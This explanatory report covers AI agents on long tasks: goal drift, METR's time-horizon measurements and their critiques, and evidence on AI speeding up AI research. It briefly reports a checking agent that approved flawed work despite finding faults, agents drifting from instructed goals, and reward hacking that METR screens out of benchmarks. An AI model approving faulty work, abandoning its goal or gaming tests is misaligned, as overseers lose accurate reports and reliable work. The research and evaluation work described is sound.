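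If errors are independent, an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, but real errors often cluster. Suppose half of all 100-step runs are perfect and the other half have a 98% chance of being right at each step. The average accuracy per step is still 99%, but about 57% of runs finish without an error, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 99% chance of being right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes this kind of pattern in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, in some runs for over 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the context window filling up.

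A second check as good as the first would raise the 90% to 99% if the two failed independently, but it would add nothing if it missed the same errors. Correlated failure is a real danger when one model does the work and a similar one judges it. In Anthropic's experiments with agents that build software, an early version of the checking agent found genuine faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it stricter, though it still missed bugs.

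### Goal drift

Errors also stop being independent when an agent uses its past behaviour as a guide to what to do next. This can cause goal drift, a gradual departure from the original instructions. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found some drift in every model they tested over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. They traced part of it to the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text.

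*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. An agent managed investments with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from small fluctuations. Newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Some continued to drift, including Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that did not reason first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably did so.

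The experiment used a short trading game and models that are now about a year old or more. But the same situation arises in long runs when a stronger model takes over from a cheaper one, as at Salesforce. The stronger model there received files and a fresh statement of the task instead of the full transcript, which should leave it less bad behaviour to imitate, though Menon and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

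### Can better memory replace a longer window?

Better memory can replace much of a longer context window when the work leaves records the agent can reread. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did as well when they had to compact their context at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000, and recursive language models answered questions about inputs of up to 11 million tokens with a window of 272,000. Memory is a poor substitute when the agent can't tell in advance which details will matter, or when it must compare many of them at once and can't split the comparison into smaller ones.

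A model that uses its context window well can also do without parts of the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it detected that its window was nearly full, so Anthropic's scaffold restarted it with an empty context and a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Anthropic dropped the restarts. The newer model's window was no larger, so the improvement came from how the model used it.

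A run of several days needs records in files outside the model, however large the context window, because a crash may erase the window's contents and because another agent or a person may need to find out why an experiment stopped. It is less clear how much a larger window would add to good files, because Salle and colleagues did not test thresholds above 380,000 tokens and their tasks took hours, not days.

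## The time horizon: measuring how long a task models can complete

METR's time horizon depends on how long each task takes a person and how often the agent completes it. The agent's own running time, such as the ten days that Salesforce's agent ran, does not affect the horizon.

### Timing people and running agents

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

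To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them doing it. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If they take two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long, while the ordinary average would be five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

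The people who are timed have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the program would probably be faster.

The agent then makes six to eight separate attempts at each task, with a limit on time and tokens. The scaffold can affect the result, so a time horizon applies to a model in a particular scaffold. When METR ran the same tasks on two software platforms, the estimated time horizon for OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes on one and 78 minutes on the other, and o3's scores were significantly higher on the first.

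### From success rates to a horizon

An agent's successes usually become rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here p(*t*) is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as doubling it from ten hours to twenty. METR picks the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight, so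 that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and *b* is 0.6. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. Setting p(*t*) to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h* × 2^(−ln 4 / *b*) = 5 × 2^(−2.31) ≈ 1 hour.

The same curve gives the model an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a ten-hour task and 23% for a twenty-hour one. Its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp limit at five hours.

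Some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. On this curve, that would limit the model to tasks of about three minutes, but a figure so far from the middle of the curve is unreliable. A co-author of the original study, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in them, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

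A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Rerunning an agent after a failure will therefore help less often than one would expect from the 50% success rate.

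### The record from 2019 to early 2026

METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper, which found that the longest horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table combines the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

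| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Only the last figure in this table, for Opus 4.6, includes the correction, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

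Even so, progress was faster than forecasters had expected. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the predicted horizon within weeks. The suite has 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, which left few tasks hard enough to show its limit.

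In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Measuring stronger models would require longer tasks.

### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks, called TH2, include some that would take people far longer than anything in the earlier suite. Others are more open-ended, and models did worse than people on the ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

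*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. That is nearly 700 times GPT-4's horizon in 2023. The paper's updated estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The next table compares this with the earlier estimates and converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

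| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) | 10 times |

All the recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter than the original seven months. They do not show that growth is still speeding up, because 131 days is about 4.3 months, well inside the new interval. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The original suite gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and METR attributes the drop to 131 days mainly to a somewhat different mix of tasks.

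In what it calls a naive extrapolation, METR extended the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic chart and reached 200-hour tasks in July 2027. The figures above give nearly the same date. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, which at 3.6 months each is a little over eight months from November 2026. A doubling time of 2.1 months would move the date to April 2027, and 4.9 months would move it to about November 2027. The original paper's trend had put a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

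The extrapolation is naive because nothing guarantees that the line will stay straight. It could bend upwards, since a system that matched people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and growth would have to accelerate to reach it. Longer horizons could also become hard to interpret, because most months-long jobs involve other people, and the original suite has no task in which the agent works back and forth with a human. One of the original study's authors, writing for METR, asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone, and concludes that the present tasks are not enough to tell.

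### Too few long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because the suite has so few long tasks, whether timed or estimated. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve. If the few long tasks in a sample happen to be ones the model can solve, the estimated horizon rises sharply.

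The defence is that the trend depends much less on any one model. The longest tasks in the suite are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so an error of a factor of two at the top changes the slope over the whole period only slightly. Suppose the leading horizon rises from one minute to 30 hours, which is 10.8 doublings. If METR has overestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two, the true rise is 9.8 doublings, and the doubling time is only 10% longer than estimated.

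The same error distorts a trend more when the trend covers a shorter period. A rise from one hour to 30 hours is 4.9 doublings, so losing one of them makes the doubling time 26% longer. Tom Cunningham of METR has warned that a systematic error in the long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in the 2025 data. The seven-month trend since 2019 is therefore more reliable than the faster recent ones. The longer tasks in the November update raise the ceiling on the time horizons METR can measure, but they reduce this error only as far as METR knows how long they take people.

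### Reward hacking and familiar tasks

Reward hacking would inflate a model's horizon, so METR checks for it in both the tasks and the models' runs. For Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, some of them because they were easy to cheat on. After each evaluation, METR searches the records for suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches. Several people review those runs and change the score where necessary. Reviewers could still miss a subtle hack and count it as a success.

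Developers could also raise a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks, even without meaning to. In 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks had lengths in that range, and their topics were public. Any task that a program can score is also suitable for reinforcement learning, so models may get more practice at such tasks than at those that are harder to score.

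METR tested for one form of this by leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, so a few tasks can change a leading model's horizon by several hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its scores are probably genuine.

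### The choice of curve

Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve fits these failures poorly. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-second task and the model fails, the fitting method applies a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the curve had given it a 90% chance. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to flatten the whole curve. For a strong model, a flatter curve usually means a longer 50% horizon, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours that would lower the curve at long task lengths.

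METR demonstrated the problem by changing the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These changes generally stayed within the published confidence intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is limited evidence for the quality of the original curve.

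Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data, using one flexible curve for all the models. The curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, it was close to METR's straight line. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps look the same on METR's chart.

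To check that their curves did more than fit the same data more closely, they predicted the results for groups of task families left out of the fitting. Their curves beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The largest corrections were for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of these corrected horizons fell outside METR's original intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Neither method uses release dates, so neither can build a trend into the results. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without using human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability more accurately than it converts ability into hours. Nobody could have predicted the flat stretch from the straight line,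 and there might be another among tasks that take hundreds of hours.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a separate criticism. It argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. However, METR's alternative curves raised the 80% horizon. METR also fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the hard ones should already affect its slope somewhat. The disagreement makes the 80% figures doubtful, but the same critique finds that a tenfold correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it would lower every model's horizon by a similar proportion.

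### Uncertain human times

METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact, although the timings vary widely. According to METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size probably inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated.

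To estimate the effect, METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. For Opus 4.6 this suggested a 50% horizon of roughly seven to nine hours, 25 to 40% shorter than the published one. The method is imprecise, and in some simulations the added error made no difference. In a simpler test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

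Failed human attempts could push the estimates the other way. If someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that. METR counts only successful attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failures and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

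The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster and make the tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

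People also fail at tasks, especially long ones. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would match people in about 2026 or 2027 if the trend continued. The measure is fairer in principle, but it depends heavily on human failures that METR considers uninformative. If many of those people gave up because they were tired or short of time, the measure overstates the models' ability.

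### One horizon for each kind of work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR accepts much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which is rare in ordinary jobs, and agents in the original study did worse on the messier tasks. The horizon also varies by field. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it had no correlation with how often a model succeeded.

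A horizon of a working week therefore applies to clearly specified tasks in software and related areas. It does not mean that an agent can take over any job for a week.

### The horizon without written-out reasoning

Researchers have also calculated time horizons for models that must answer immediately, without written reasoning or tools. The tasks include mathematics problems, puzzles and questions about code. Earlier in 2026, the best models had a 50% horizon of about three minutes on these tasks, and it had been doubling about once a year. GPT-5.5's horizon was three minutes, with an interval from under one minute to about an hour.

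GPT-6 Astra then did so well that the method stopped working. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 31 sets of short-answer questions. Because it failed so few of the longer tasks, the fitted curve was nearly flat and gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. Critics objected that this assumption would be too pessimistic if Astra could solve many problems of two to four hours, which they thought it might well do. Results for individual sets of questions ranged from 15 seconds for one type of number puzzle to more than two hours for detecting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions. As with the 16-hour notice, better estimates will require longer tasks.

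Even 40 minutes is only a sixtieth of a working week. The two figures come from different tasks, and METR's agents can run programs and see the results, so written reasoning can't account for the whole difference. But the difference is consistent with the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, in which models got much further when they reasoned first. Long tasks still seem to depend on intermediate results that the model writes down, in its reasoning or in files. People can read much of that text to see how an agent reached its answer. If Astra's horizon is 15 minutes or more, horizons have grown at least fivefold since GPT-5.5, in well under a year, and models can now do more of their thinking where nobody can read it.

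## How far the measured trend carries over to research work

Researchers often lack the clear instructions and automatic marking that come with METR's tasks. Many people draw conclusions about such work from METR's chart anyway. According to Transformer, people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Applied to research, the argument is:

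1. The length of benchmark task that agents can complete doubles every few months.
2. It will keep doubling until agents can complete tasks that take people months.
3. An agent that can complete a benchmark task of a given length can complete a research task of the same length.
4. Research consists entirely of such tasks.
5. Therefore AI will soon automate research.

The growth so far is well established, but nobody knows how long it will last. It is easier to test whether the growth carries over from benchmark tasks to research tasks, especially in AI research, because AI companies keep records of the work their researchers give to agents. AI research is also a favourable case for automation because much of the work is programming and the experiments run on computers.

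Research takes more judgment than most benchmarks do, meaning more decisions without clear and fast feedback. A programmer who changes a line of code can run the tests and see within minutes whether it worked. A new training method may have an equally clear result, but only after weeks of computation. Researchers can disagree for years about whether a question was worth asking. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such decisions, as Newsroom America notes, so models may improve more slowly at making them.

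### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

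Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Agents are therefore not always better at programming than at other work. Task length could explain some of the difference, since monitoring a training run may take a person less time than rewriting a serving system.

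OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure only improvement in the agents. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of debugging jobs and 20% of design jobs. If researchers switch from an even mix to 90% debugging, the overall success rate rises from 40% to 56% although the agent is no better. In an earlier report under the same title, from September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would instead hide some of the improvement.

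In the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Those may well include many of the tasks that took the most judgment. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while the project's code can take thousands of lines.

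OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and allows human help.

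Researchers find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of the quality of the results. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

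An agent that fails more than half the time can still save work if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If the researcher checks every result and redoes the failures, they spend on average the checking time plus 54% of three hours. Delegating saves time only if checking takes less than the other 46%, or about 83 minutes. Running a test suite takes far less than that, but deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion may take longer.

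### Are real horizons much shorter?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Naam estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and compares it with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the leading models on September 1, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

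Naam argues that benchmark designers need tasks a program can grade, so they choose clear-cut ones and leave out the messier work that fills a real job. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts would predict.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The table uses the version of METR's curve that passes through both success rates when the two groups of tasks are assigned lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

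| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure and barely grows. The 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, but is still an eighteenth of the roughly 40 hours in METR's November update. All four horizons are approximate because each curve is based on two points, the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, and the change in what researchers delegated affects every figure in the table.

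The main reply to Naam is that horizons on real work are rising too. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 40 hours in about 21 months. The benchmark trend would then have the right direction but be off by nearly two years. But this reply works only for jobs where a 50% success rate is good enough. Where a failed attempt is expensive or hard to detect, the 80% horizon matters more, and it has shown little growth to extrapolate.

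Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Suppose an agent can't complete 15% of tasks, whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks access to a file or the request contains a mistake. It must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If the steepness of METR's curve, *b*, is 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a fifth but shortens the 50% horizon by only a third. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's 33-fold gap at 80%, but not much of the 18-fold gap at 50%.

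Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the two measures count. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong will usually step in, so the task doesn't count as an unassisted success even if the agent would have recovered. No one interrupts METR's agents. Automatic marking can also be too generous, because code that passes every test may still need rework before anyone can use it. But some of the gap is probably real. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

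### Tasks that call for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The results on test design have improved, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar". METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so "above the bar" cannot mean that Opus 5.5 produced a test they wanted to use. These two ratings are also too coarse to give a doubling time. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read and score each attempt, so data accumulate slowly, and the scores depend on what those experts value.

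The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to find the context they needed and use ordinary tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the jobs, because a project plan can meet most of the criteria and still be useless if it addresses the wrong question.

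A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation whose staff set both the tasks and the standard, so another employer might have been easier to satisfy. Still, the result is direct evidence that these models' high benchmark scores did not fully carry over to research-related jobs.

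Lack of feedback may explain the poor results on METR's design task. The model has to work out what METR's researchers would find useful, and it can't tell as it works whether it has succeeded. An agent asked to lower another model's error rate would see the new rate after every experiment and could adjust its approach. Models may therefore become good at searching for an answer to a given question well before they can reliably decide which questions are worth pursuing.

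### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which could be too favourable.

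Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the part that researchers chose to delegate, so the two figures are not comparable. A company that gave its agents only the easiest tenth of its work could report a success rate of 90% while people still did the other nine-tenths.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. It may be harder, since people have good reason to delegate the easiest work first.

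### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A more direct test is whether research produces results faster when agents do more of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

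Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, because nobody can observe Anthropic over the same year without its agents. It also uses benchmarks to measure progress. A faster rise in benchmark scores shows that Anthropic is getting better at raising them, which may or may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

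Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The argument has four steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Let these contribute *c* and *m* to the rate of progress.
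2. If progress doubles while *c* stays the same, better methods must now contribute 2(*c* + *m*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times as much as before. That is three times if the two were equal, and 2.5 times if *c* was half of *m*. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.
3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of their product. Two to three times the progress with the same computing power then requires four to nine times the labour.
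4. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the speed-up needed today may be around ten.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends strongly on the third step. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making progress on methods three times as fast takes 4.8 times the labour, not nine. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, close to Cotra's ten, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey the report relied on. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

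A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the 26% estimate. If the work that Claude led in August had taken people no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To reach a factor of ten, people would also have had to do the other 74% of the work 7.4 times as fast. Agents may help that much with work they don't lead, and Claude's share may have grown by October. Otherwise, the speed-up in labour must be well below ten.

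Research can also speed up a great deal without being fully automated. OpenAI's September report says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI expects the work hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and to limit further progress. If agents did three-quarters of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go four times as fast, and researchers would spend all their time on the remaining quarter.

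## What it means to do research without human direction

At OpenAI, agents carry out many research tasks while people set the priorities and judge the results, so that research is only partly autonomous. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* uses "autonomous" for a system that can act "without external supervision or control", and *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* notes that autonomy can be partial or full. Neither definition specifies which parts of the research a system must control to count as autonomous.

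### Who makes each decision

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates autonomy from L0 to L4 at each of five stages of research, because a system can work alone at one stage and depend on people at the next. In the yeast gene search, either a person or the system had to choose the problem, form the hypothesis, design the test, run it, interpret the data and accept the result. A system's autonomy is the share of these six decisions that it makes without a person. This share can mislead, because a system that makes five of the six may still owe most of its success to the person who chose the problem.

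Automation means that a machine does the work, whoever makes the decisions. A laboratory robot that applies a fixed procedure to a thousand samples automates the test but decides almost nothing. An agent that chose the hypothesis and designed the experiment while a technician pipetted by hand would have a lot of autonomy, with little automation.

An AI system can also work unattended for hours and still produce flawed research. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked Kosmos, an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific, to use public data to find out why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment. Kosmos worked for about eight hours on 111 subtasks and produced a convincing, well-illustrated report that claimed several major discoveries. But it had missed two highly relevant datasets,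 and it had treated two nearly identical datasets as independent when testing its models. Kosmos had made most of the decisions between the question and the report, and the people who set the question then had to find the errors.

### Hard cases

Suppose someone types a single sentence that names a famous open problem, and a model returns a proof the next day. The model worked autonomously from the first idea to the finished proof, but a person chose the problem, and people had already decided that it was worth solving, how to state it precisely and what would count as a solution. A proof checker can automate much of the verification, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

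In another case, a system produces a thousand results and people publish three. People decide which results to accept, and their choice can make a poor system look good. If the system tests 1,000 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass, and people could publish three of those. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts there were. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports this for a small project, which began with more than 135 machine-learning papers and narrowed them to four research ideas, with help from model reviewers and advice from the papers' authors. Even after this careful selection, three of the ideas failed and one became a finished paper.

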